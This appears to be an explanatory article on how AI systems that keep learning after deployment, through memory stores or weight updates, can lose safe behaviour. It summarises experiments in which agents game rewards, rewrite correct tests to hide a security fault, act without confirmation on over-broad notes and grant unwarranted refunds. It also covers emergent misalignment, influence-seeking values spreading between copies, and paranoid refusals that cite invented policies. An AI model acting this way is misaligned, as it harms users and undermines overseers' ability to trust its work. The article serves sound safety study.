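# Keeping a learning AI from developing harmful dispositions

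## What it means for a deployed AI to keep learning

Continual learning is lasting change in a deployed AI system's behaviour that comes from its own experience. For example, a coding assistant might stop suggesting a retired software library because engineers kept deleting the suggestion, or stop warning about insecure code because they kept dismissing the warnings. For most of the commercial history of language models, neither could happen, because developers trained, tested and released a fixed model, then replaced it some months later. Several widely used products now learn after release, which matters for safety because most safety testing is designed for models that stay the same until they are replaced.

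### The parts of a learning system

A coding assistant used by engineers at a payments company is built on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The network has many simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 explainer in the AI publication Transformer, describes training as the gradual adjustment of these weights. The weights start out random. Developers feed in examples and repeatedly adjust the weights until the outputs are useful, and in later rounds they reward helpful answers and the refusal of harmful requests. The model's abilities and tendencies at release are all stored in its weights.

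An engineer at the company opens a session, one continuous conversation with the assistant. Everything in it, including the files the assistant opens, goes into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. If the engineer types at ten o'clock that all amounts are in cents, the assistant can still apply the rule at eleven, because the sentence is still in the window. When the session closes, the rule is lost, and the next morning the assistant makes the same mistake.

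A memory store lets an AI system carry information between sessions without changing its weights, by saving text or data in one session and reading it in later ones. Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, keeps its store as ordinary text files. Anthropic says that each session starts with a fresh context window, and the program then loads notes the model wrote earlier about the user's corrections and preferences. Only the first 200 lines of the index file load automatically, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less. The model opens the detailed notes when a task requires them. The user can read, edit or delete any of these files.

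Suppose the payments company wants to restore its assistant to how it was last Tuesday. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights at one moment, is enough only if the change was in the weights. If the trouble came from a note in the memory store or a tool someone connected on Wednesday, the company needs a snapshot, a saved copy of everything learned that affects behaviour: weights, memory store, instructions, tools and settings.

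A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. An assistant might have a disposition to run the tests before declaring a job finished, to refuse to write code that skims money from customers' accounts, or to treat every unusual request as a probable attack. Dispositions differ from facts the assistant knows, such as that the test suite needs a local database. An unintended change in dispositions is called drift, whether it happens suddenly or over months.

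### Four levels, and one equation

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) classifies AI systems by where they store what they learn. It starts with a frozen system, which keeps nothing, and adds three levels of learning.

| Level | What carries the lesson | How long it lasts | At the payments company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | It does not last | The assistant handles each request as if it were the first |
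| Within a session | The context window | Until the session ends | "Amounts are in cents" holds until the engineer logs off |
| Through storage | The memory store | Until someone edits or deletes it | The rule about cents sits in a text file and loads every morning |
| Through weights | The model's parameters | Until later training overwrites it or someone restores a checkpoint | The model writes amounts in cents with no note to remind it |

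A product can learn at any combination of these levels, and most products that learn through storage also learn within the session. Continual learning here means lasting change, so it includes learning through storage and weights but not learning within a session, which is lost when the session ends. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term more broadly to include all three.

Their formal description fits every level. At any moment the system has a state, *z*, which holds everything that past experience has left in it: text in the window, stored notes, weights. An input *x* arrives. The system draws its output *y* at random from a distribution that depends on both:

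*y* ~ *p*( · | *z*, *x* )

Then comes feedback, *r*. The engineer accepts the code, deletes it or complains about it. An update rule, written here as *U*, turns all of this into the next state:

*z*′ = *U*( *z*, *x*, *y*, *r* )

In a frozen system, *z*′ always equals *z*, so the same question always gets the same distribution of answers, but in a learning system *z*′ can differ from *z*. Suppose an engineer asks for a function that handles dates (*x*), the assistant writes one with an outdated library (*y*), and the engineer replaces the library and complains (*r*). Depending on the level at which the system learns, *z*′ now contains the complaint itself, a line in a file, or slight changes to a few billion weights, and the same *x* gets a different answer the next week.

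Two features of this equation cause much of the difficulty later on. First, the next input often depends on the last output, since engineers react to what the assistant gave them, so the system partly shapes what it learns. Second, copies of the assistant diverge. The payments company and a hospital may start with identical assistants and have quite different ones by the summer, unless the developer pools the learning from all customers into one shared model, which Pacchiardi and colleagues also allow for.

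They exclude ordinary releases of new versions and one-off retraining ordered by a customer, because neither involves continuous, automatic adaptation to experience. Some cases are borderline, including one of the products described below.

### Why developers want it

Anyone who has used an AI system that doesn't learn can easily see why learning is useful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant whose training data ends in January. It has no information about libraries released in March, cannot pick up a team's conventions, and repeats a mistake after a hundred corrections. GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, similarly complains that when an AI retains nothing between sessions, users must either explain their codebase repeatedly or maintain long instruction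 files by hand.

The measured benefits vary a lot depending on who measured them. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the retailer Rakuten credits memory with cutting its agents' first-pass errors by 97%. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in the legal software maker Harvey's own tests of a related feature. Both figures come from customers and appear in a vendor's announcements, and they probably reflect tasks where an agent without memory kept running into the same problem.

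Controlled comparisons show smaller gains. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, retrained its Composer model on the reactions of real users and compared versions on live traffic. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Gains of this size are still worthwhile at Cursor's scale. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues also argue that laboratory training cannot fully replace live experience, because a developer can simulate the computer on which the assistant works fairly well, but the user is much harder to simulate.

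### What a frozen system gives the tester

An outside evaluator tests a model and writes a report on it, and the developer then releases the model. The Oxford Martin piece points out that this procedure works because the released model is the same one that was tested. If the model refuses to write malware in the laboratory, it has the same tendency to refuse on a customer's machine months later. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the result also carries over from one user to another. One round of testing can stand for millions of users only because every user gets the same system.

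Continual learning removes both guarantees. The payments company's engineers work with *M* on the first day and then with a series of successors that no evaluator has seen, while the report on *M* slowly goes out of date. Programs that monitor a system in use have the same problem, since developers tune them on the released version. A pre-release test remains good evidence about the starting point, *z* at time zero, but becomes weaker evidence about the current system as *U* changes it.

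### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

When a network learns something new by changing its weights, it can also abruptly lose what it knew before. Researchers first saw this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in very small networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer reports that it still happens in large language models, with some evidence that the larger ones forget more.

A toy model with a single weight, *w*, shows why learning a new task can make a model worse at an old one. Suppose the error on the old task is (*w* − 0.8)² and the error on the new task is (*w* − 0.2)². Training on the old task has set *w* to 0.8, where the old error is zero. Training on the new task alone then lowers the new error by moving *w* to 0.2, which raises the old error to 0.36. The training procedure worked as intended, but it had no examples of the old task to pull *w* back towards 0.8.

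If the developer mixes old examples in with the new, *w* settles at 0.5 and each task has an error of 0.09. This is a simple case of the conflict between plasticity, the capacity to learn new lessons, and stability, the capacity to keep old ones. With only one weight, any gain in one reduces the other. A real model has billions of weights, and often some setting of them serves both tasks well, but training on new examples alone does not steer the model toward that setting. Brains seem to ease the conflict by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly. Engineers have partial remedies, such as mixing in old data, or freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones.

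The toy model also gives no reason to expect safe behaviour to survive new training better than other skills, because nothing in it marks a task as important. A model learns to refuse to write malware through training, just as it learns Python, and according to the Oxford Martin piece, nothing separates the weights behind the two. Safe behaviour may even be more likely to be lost. The payments company's engineers ask for Python hundreds of times a day, so new training keeps reinforcing it, while a request that calls for a refusal might come once a month.

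This argument is based on mechanism, and how fast the erosion happens in practice has to be measured. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the loss of safety behaviour as already occurring within long sessions, and consider it similarly plausible in systems that learn by storing information or updating their weights.

A memory store does not overwrite old skills in this way, because the model's weights do not change. However, Claude Code does not load notes past line 200 of its index at the start of a session, so adding too many new lessons can push an old one past that line.

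### What is on the market at the end of 2026

Learning through storage is now an ordinary feature. ChatGPT has had it since April 2024, at first as a list of notes that users mostly had to ask it to save. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the replacement, which began to roll out in June 2026. A background process reviews past conversations and rewrites the memory as circumstances change, so "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" in August. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can also draw on files and connected services such as email, depending on the user's plan and region.

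Claude Code's automatic notes are on by default when it runs on the user's own machine. GitHub's Copilot Memory, which is in public preview, stores facts about a codebase with pointers to the supporting code. It checks those pointers before each use and deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. In May 2026, Anthropic was offering memory in public beta to companies that build their own agents. It also had a more limited research preview of a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and edits the memory, with or without a person's approval.

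Learning through weights is much rarer, but it has reached the public. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor retrains the model that suggests an engineer's next edit. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor releases a new checkpoint every 1.5 to 2 hours. In Jain's simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Training therefore teaches the model to stay silent when *p* is below 0.25. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

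By March 2026 Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a more capable model that carries out whole tasks, and releasing a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. It is debatable whether this counts as continual learning under Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition, because each checkpoint is a new version that must pass a set of tests before release, and all users share it. For judging safety it is close enough, because users' reactions change the weights several times a day. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Trajectory sells this method to other companies, automatically retraining openly available models on feedback from a customer's own applications, and that Nvidia is among its clients.

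The big general-purpose assistants do not work this way. In January 2026 both Transformer and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described these assistants' weights as frozen between releases, and the memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic have added since then work by storing information rather than changing the weights. Separately from memory, OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user's settings allow it.

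Models that update their own weights while in use are still experimental. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network that updates itself when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Google's Nested Learning approach gives some layers fast-changing weights and others slow-changing ones, and the test model had at most 1.3 billion weights, which is very small by commercial standards. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights directly edited some of them and raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

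### One channel for good and bad lessons

The update rule *U* takes in the state, the input, the output and the feedback, but no label that marks a lesson as good. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues report, the reward signal that made Composer's edits more durable also taught it two bad habits. The training process at first discarded any example in which the model issued a malformed command to one of its tools. The model came to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts then didn't count against it. The team fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The team noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was falling, and changed the reward.

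Stored text has the same weakness. When GitHub (2026) built its memory system, it worried most about memories that were outdated, wrong or planted by an attacker. Its engineers seeded test repositories with false memories to see how the agents would respond.

Screening out falsehoods would not be enough, because a lesson can be true and useful where the system learned it but harmful elsewhere. An engineer at the payments company, tired of confirmations, tells the assistant to skip the approval step when it resets the test database. The assistant saves a note that this user prefers to skip approval for database resets. The note is accurate and saves time for three weeks. Then a colleague connects the live database, and the note could lead the assistant to reset it without approval.

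## How ordinary success can wear down safe behaviour

The assistant that saved a note about skipping approval for database resets was invented, but researchers have run a similar experiment. It tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software tools. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave these agents small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then loaded that note into a new session with a simulated task in which a mistake would be serious.

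In one case, a user waived confirmation for deleting some benchmark results, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note that the user did not want to confirm actions. In a later session, a user asked it to apply the month's payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model applied the settings in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

Across 300 such scenarios, notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6, depending on the type of task, and to 35–58% for Claude Opus 4.7. The notes all came from routine coding tasks, but they raised the rate about as much in everyday tasks, such as cancelling a home visit at which a carer gives a patient glaucoma drops.

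Liang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, the agent can write a note that covers far more situations than the original exchange justifies. Here the exchange's lesson applies only to deleting a few disposable files, so if the agent writes "do not ask for confirmation" and follows that note to the letter, it will do harm. Second, the agent can write a careful note but then apply it to situations the note doesn't cover.

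The experiments showed both faults. Model judges rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. Yet the narrower notes still led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest. Raw transcripts of the original exchange, which contain no rewording, raised the unsafe rate to between 10% and 60%. A company that deleted its assistant's broad notes would therefore remove only part of the problem.

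Lessons about tone and testing spread in the same way. After users in distress asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%. After users complained about uncritical feedback, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In another set-up, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating out-of-date software tests, then encountered a correct test that had caught a broken permission check. Agents with notes rewrote the test to hide the fault in 33 of 60 attempts, while agents without memory did so in none of 15. Across 50 faults of this kind, Sonnet 4.6 hid 52% after a single earlier session, up from 11%.

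Liang and colleagues built these scenarios to provoke the failure, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in real use. The figures also vary a lot by model. On tasks that called for confirmation, notes raised the unsafe rate of Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, only from about 1% to about 5%. But the effect was not consistently smaller in stronger models. On coding tasks whose tests a model can pass only by cheating, notes raised the cheating rate of Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74%, while the rate rose by 4 points for the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and by 1 point for Fable 5.

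### Learning to act instead of refusing

Refusals can weaken even when no user has asked for fewer checks, as one had in the payment example. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies that succeeded. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model whose weights stayed fixed throughout. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious software, with and without the saved strategies in its context window. Adding the strategies lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the share of successful attacks from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it neither refused nor produced a successful attack in the remaining quarter of cases.

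The agent with memory in that comparison also had a much longer prompt, and long prompts can degrade a model's behaviour whatever they contain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for prompt length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They collected experience only from harmless web and household tasks, and all seven of their models became more likely to carry out harmful requests. On one set of harmful web tasks, the rate for GPT-4o rose from 37% to 51%. The rate was 38% when they replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, so nearly all of the increase came from the content of the experience.

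A record of harmless tasks may wear down safe behaviour because its lessons describe how to finish a task but not when to leave one alone. Zhao and colleagues read through the cases in which a model had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. Most involved lessons about getting things done, such as how to open a container and put something inside, or how to light a flame. Retrieving more of these lessons at once made behaviour worse.

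In a minority of cases, the model had already tried the harmful action and failed, which was counted as safe, and the experience only taught it the correct output format. These cases made up between 18% and 39% of the switches on household tasks, depending on the model, so part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in competence. This is still a problem for whoever runs the system, because the harmful action now works. Adding records of past refusals reduced the harm, but it also made the models refuse harmless requests.

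Selecting for success can weaken refusals even without a memory store. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to improve the sequence of steps a model follows to solve coding problems. After 20 rounds, the best sequence looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them into one. But refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favour detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless mock-up.

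A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose the model makes three independent attempts at each request, refuses each time with probability 0.363, and the combining step picks a compliant answer whenever there is one. The system then refuses only if all three attempts are refusals, which has probability 0.363³, or about 4.8%. The match is partly luck, because real requests differ in how often the model refuses them. Still, the calculation shows how a step that improves quality can remove most refusals without changing the model.

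### One rewarded refund

The most striking failure in Shao and colleagues' experiments came from a customer service agent. The agent handled 100 simulated requests in a row, and after each one the system stored the customer's score and comments in the agent's memory. Every ten rounds the researchers tested the agent on ten separate queries. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings.

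This is a useful demonstration that a single incident can matter, but it does not measure how often that happens.

The curve comes from only one model and ten test queries. The scoring instructions in Shao and colleagues' appendix are also odd, because they describe a customer who gives a high score only when a sales representative lies about a drone. If the service agent received such feedback, the experiment shows what happens when customers reward misconduct, which is a harsher test than rewarding ordinary success.

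A larger experiment avoids some of these problems. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with three past successes and three past failures for the agent to consult. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. Without these histories, none of the models did so. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring replies had earned good ratings told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Shao and colleagues wrote the histories by hand to be misleading, so the result is better evidence of how readily models follow a bad pattern than of how often real work produces one.

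### Training on self-made exercises

When a system learns by updating its weights, it can lose safe behaviour more slowly, and the cause can be harder to trace. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding exercises, solves them and learns from the results. The exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell in all four models, by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. In the two models that specialised in code, the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten, safety declined steadily, and no single step accounted for the decline.

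Those starting figures are low because Absolute Zero begins with base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how fast a well-trained commercial assistant would become less safe. A second test started from a model that already operated computers for users. After it trained on tasks of increasing difficulty, its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell on CAPTCHA pages.

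The one-weight example in the previous section predicts this pattern, because the exercises reward coding skill and nothing in them pulls the weights back towards refusing. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is also shallow to begin with, so small changes wear it away. A short round of safety training after the exercises recovered only part of the loss.

### When breaking a rule pays

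In the experiments above, safety declined as a side effect. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when experience directly rewards an agent for breaking a rule. The title refers to a shift in which recent rewards come to outweigh the preferences a developer trained into a model, and each rewarded violation then makes the next more likely.

In one set of scenarios, a baker is told to buy flour only from Store A, but Store B is cheaper. Han and colleagues first trained small models to follow such rules, then had them make six decisions in which breaking the rule brought a larger reward and the models could see the full history. Llama-3.1-8B with the more effective training broke the rules 7.8% of the time on the first decision and 20.3% by the sixth. Without that training, its rate rose from 50.0% to 73.4%. Han and colleagues call the protection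 fragile, which seems too strong for this model, since the trained version ended well below where the untrained one began. The description fits Qwen3-8B better, since the same training held violations to 23.4% on the first decision, but they reached 46.9% by the sixth.

Another experiment concerns the use of a calculation tool. In a 2026 revision, the agent goes through up to five rounds of experience, summarising its past results before each new choice. A correct answer earns 1.2 and a wrong one earns nothing. Using the tool costs 0.7, and reasoning without it costs 0.2. If the chance of a correct answer is *p* with the tool and *q* without it, the tool pays only when

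1.2*p* − 0.7 > 1.2*q* − 0.2, or *p* − *q* > 0.42 (approximately).

The agent gets easy sums right with or without the tool, so not using it is the better choice, and the agent learns this from experience. This habit causes trouble when the agent faces a hard problem in the last round and still doesn't use the tool.

The original version used four rounds and different costs. Qwen3-8B's tool use fell from 8% to 2%, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 33% to 21%. The best version trained to use the tool stopped using it entirely, and its accuracy fell from 83% to 54%. Giving up the tool can't explain most of that drop, because a model that used it on 8% of problems can lose at most 8 points. Han and colleagues also blame shallow habits picked up from the easy problems.

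To study how a choice spreads, Han and colleagues gave eight agents an imaginary $1 million each and let them decide, over three rounds, whether to invest in a shared pool. In one version, everyone's money grew by 20% if at least four agents invested; otherwise, the investors lost 20% and the others kept what they had. The researchers had trained the agents to prefer not investing, yet in one recorded game five invested in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. An agent that expected four others to invest had nothing to gain by joining them, so the latecomers were probably copying the majority. In games where too few agents invested in the first round, investment often fell to almost nothing.

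What Han and colleagues call "collusion" is, in the agents' instructions, an ordinary investment that hurts nobody. A baker buying cheaper flour or a model doing sums without a calculator hurts nobody either. These tasks can show that repeated reward and imitation weaken trained preferences, but not that a model would learn to write malware as easily, because developers put far more training into refusing that. The malware and web experiments of Shao, Zhao and their colleagues are better evidence about harmful requests.

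### Emergent misalignment

The agents discussed so far mostly did more of what had worked before. A more alarming possibility is that training on a narrow task changes how a model behaves on unrelated ones. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have mainly studied it through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code. When asked about topics unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

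Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data, and that does not merely reflect a loss of ability. An emergently misaligned model may offer harmful advice to someone who asked an innocent question, unlike a model that has only lost its refusals, which helps people who ask for something harmful, such as malware.

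*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with the strongest cases among models above 200 billion weights. It appeared after the models had learned the intended task, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the task performance. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that early stopping removed the problem in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

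Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character already latent in the model. Others attribute the problem to the bad intent that the examples imply, or to the training process itself. Measurements are also unreliable, since many studies use fifty questions or fewer, and the results depend on which questions are asked and which model grades the answers. Domingues and colleagues built a test with 3,202 items and found that two models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways.

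Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence about ordinary deployment than it may seem. In the classic experiments, researchers train a model on examples chosen to be bad in the same way. A deployed assistant's experience is mixed, and most of it is good work for honest users. Shao, Zhao, Liang and their colleagues studied that sort of experience and measured narrower changes, such as more compliance, less checking and more flattery.

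The two kinds of data aren't fully separate, though. Domingues and colleagues list cases in which emergent misalignment followed from examples that each looked innocuous, and from reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task properly. Cursor's Composer learned mild forms of reward hacking from its users' reactions, so ordinary feedback can at least produce one of the known triggers.

### Values that change through reflection or spread between copies

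Two further routes are mostly conjecture. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that an agent that thinks about its goals could reorganise them and save the result. The researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For instance, a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian and care mainly about total welfare. The new principle gives clear answers where the old values conflicted, but some of those answers may horrify people who hold the old values.

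An agent might start this kind of reflection because its instructions conflict or it meets a situation its developers never considered. Developers may also encourage it. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will examine its values and find that it endorses them. A continually learning system can keep its conclusions and build on them.

One reasonable objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The essay replies that planning already involves questioning smaller goals, and that this habit could extend to larger ones. It is unclear whether the habit would reach an agent's most basic aims, and the essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree. In the Memory Trap experiments, an agent similarly wrote over-broad notes, replacing a particular request with a simpler, wider rule. However, those rules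 concerned working habits and a user's preferences, and an agent could adopt them without changing what it ultimately valued.

Dispositions can also spread between copies. If all the payments company's assistants share one memory store, a conclusion that one copy saves on Monday can influence every copy on Tuesday. The cases observed so far have needed human help. The essay cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", characters that appeared in conversations with chatbots and persuaded users to post text that would recreate them elsewhere. Shared memory or weight updates would let dispositions spread without that help.

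The essay takes up Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread more readily than others. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that aim on to later copies, while an agent that only wants to finish today's task has none. Influence-seeking values could therefore become common even if they were rare at first. The eight investing agents support this only slightly, because they copied a choice they could see in a shared history, and the game didn't test whether they had adopted a new value. Agents can easily copy text files, but people can read them, whereas a value that spread through weight updates would be much harder to notice.

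### Gradual and sudden change

The experiments differ in how fast behaviour changed, and an operator needs to know which pattern is under way.

| Experiment | Where the lesson was | How behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-made coding exercises (Shao and colleagues) | Weights | Steady decline over 200 steps |
| Harmless web and household tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | Memory store | Sharp early rise in harmful compliance, then a plateau, with further decline in runs beyond 800 steps |
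| Rule-breaking that pays (Han and colleagues) | History in the context window | Often a large jump by the second round, then a slower rise |
| Customer service (Shao and colleagues) | Memory store | Stable for about 50 rounds, then a collapse |
| Waived confirmations and test repairs (Liang and colleagues) | Notes | One session could be enough |

Shao and colleagues suggest that damage through weights builds up over time, while damage through memory can follow from one incident. That fits their results, but Zhao and colleagues' long runs show that damage through memory can also build up slowly.

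Gradual change is easy to miss if an operator compares each version of a system only with the one before. Suppose the system's rate of safe answers falls by 5 percentage points over 200 training steps, and the operator tests it every ten steps on 400 harmful requests. Each test shows, on average, one more unsafe answer than the last, which looks like noise. Comparing the final version with the original shows 20 more. By the time anyone notices, last week's checkpoint has most of the same problem, and there is no single training example to remove that would fix it.

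An operator has a better chance of finding the cause when the change is sudden. Shao and colleagues could find the refund by searching ten rounds of logs. An operator who catches such a change soon can delete the entry, or restore a snapshot from just before it and lose little useful learning. Catching it soon enough is difficult, because a service agent that has learned to give refunds to everyone can issue many before the next scheduled test.

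## Whether bad treatment makes an AI hostile or suspicious

The agents in the previous section mostly became too willing to act. Insults, unfair work or repeated attacks could instead teach an assistant to distrust or resist the people it serves. People often react to bad treatment this way, and language models learn from what people write. But fewer experiments have studied this than over-compliance, and the largest one measured opinions rather than actions.

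### What counts as hostile or paranoid

"Paranoid" and "hostile" can describe behaviour without implying feelings. An assistant is paranoid if it regularly distrusts people without good reason, or acts on threats and rules it has made up. It is hostile if it retaliates against people, or refuses their legitimate instructions, because of how someone treated it before. At the payments company, a paranoid assistant might refuse to run a routine backup, calling it a suspected theft and citing a security policy the company never had. A hostile one might leave a fault in the code of an engineer who had insulted it.

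It is hard to decide when distrust has a good reason, because a payments company wants its assistant to be suspicious of some requests. Suppose that 90% of attacks look odd in some way, and so do 5% of honest requests. If one request in a hundred is an attack, the chance that an odd-looking request is an attack is

(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15.

Now suppose the company's security team spends a week testing the assistant, and half of all requests are attacks. The same formula gives a probability of about 0.95 that an odd-looking request is an attack, so it makes sense to refuse every one. If the assistant still does this the week after the testing ends, about 85% of the requests it refuses will be honest, and its distrust will no longer be justified.

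How often an AI is mistreated depends heavily on who uses it. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023, drawn largely from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant, for example through insults, threats or attempts to force it to drop its rules. Visitors go there to probe models, so the rate for an office assistant may be very different. The share of conversations with harassment varied thirteenfold between models, mainly because some models attracted more users who were hostile from the first message. Users could therefore treat two copies of a learning assistant very differently, even if neither provoked them.

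### An experiment on working conditions

Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, tested whether working conditions change the political views that AI agents express. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had it summarise a technical document under strict rules. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four conditions independently:

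- **Work:** the manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback, or sent adequate work back five or six times without explaining what was wrong.
- **Pay:** the four workers received equal credits, or unequal ones based on performance, on a coin flip, or on a rule that favoured a human-operated system.
- **Manager:** the manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** the agent either heard nothing about consequences or learned that low performers might be "shut down and replaced."

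The researchers tested all 32 combinations (2 × 4 × 2 × 2). Each agent then rated its agreement with political statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

Agents whose work was repeatedly sent back expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The shift was 2–5% of the scale (roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point), and it was largest on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Sonnet 4.5 also expressed more support for redistribution, labour unions and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment, while the other two models did not. Rude managers and unequal pay made no large difference.

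Imas and colleagues argue that the shift is more meaningful than it looks, because it reached a Cohen's *d* of −0.6 for Sonnet 4.5. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If Sonnet's shift was 0.3 of a point, the standard deviation was only about 0.5. Copies of one model gave similar answers, so the shift was easy to detect even though it was only a fraction of a point. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of this size means that an agent from the repetitive condition would express less faith than one from the easy condition about two times in three.

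Each agent worked under only one combination of conditions, although Futurism described researchers making the job increasingly untenable as the experiment went on, and joked about how much abuse the technology would take. The manager's tone mattered little, but this doesn't show that treatment is irrelevant, because a manager who rejects adequate work without explanation is also treating the worker badly. The repetitive condition combined extra work, arbitrary rejection and a longer conversation. A group that revised its summaries just as often but received useful feedback would have helped to separate these causes.

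None of this is hostile behaviour as defined above. An agent can favour labour unions and still write every summary it is asked for.

### Notes that carried the shift forward

Without stored notes, the shift in attitudes should disappear when the session ends. In a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, Imas and colleagues asked agents to write two or three paragraphs for a future copy working in a different setting. New agents then received these notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, agents that received notes from the repetitive condition still showed the shift.

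Almost all of the notes described the working conditions, but few mentioned politics, so an operator who searched the memory store for political opinions would have found little. In one note, Gemini 3 Pro warned its successor about systems that enforce rules arbitrarily and told it to remember "the feeling of having no voice," but it also told the successor to "simply execute the task as given."

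The researchers call this follow-up preliminary. They also asked for whatever the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized," which invites reflection. Claude Code's notes mostly record corrections and preferences, so the effect may be weaker in a product like that. Liang and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that notes can change how an agent behaves, since their agents went on to take unsafe actions.

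### Role-play, test awareness and action

The most common objection is that the agents were role-playing. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about people in bad jobs. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) adds that modern training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits. On this view, an agent whose work is repeatedly sent back continues a familiar story about a frustrated worker. A commenter on the working-conditions post made a similar argument, that human class consciousness rests on material interests and economic dependency, which these agents lack.

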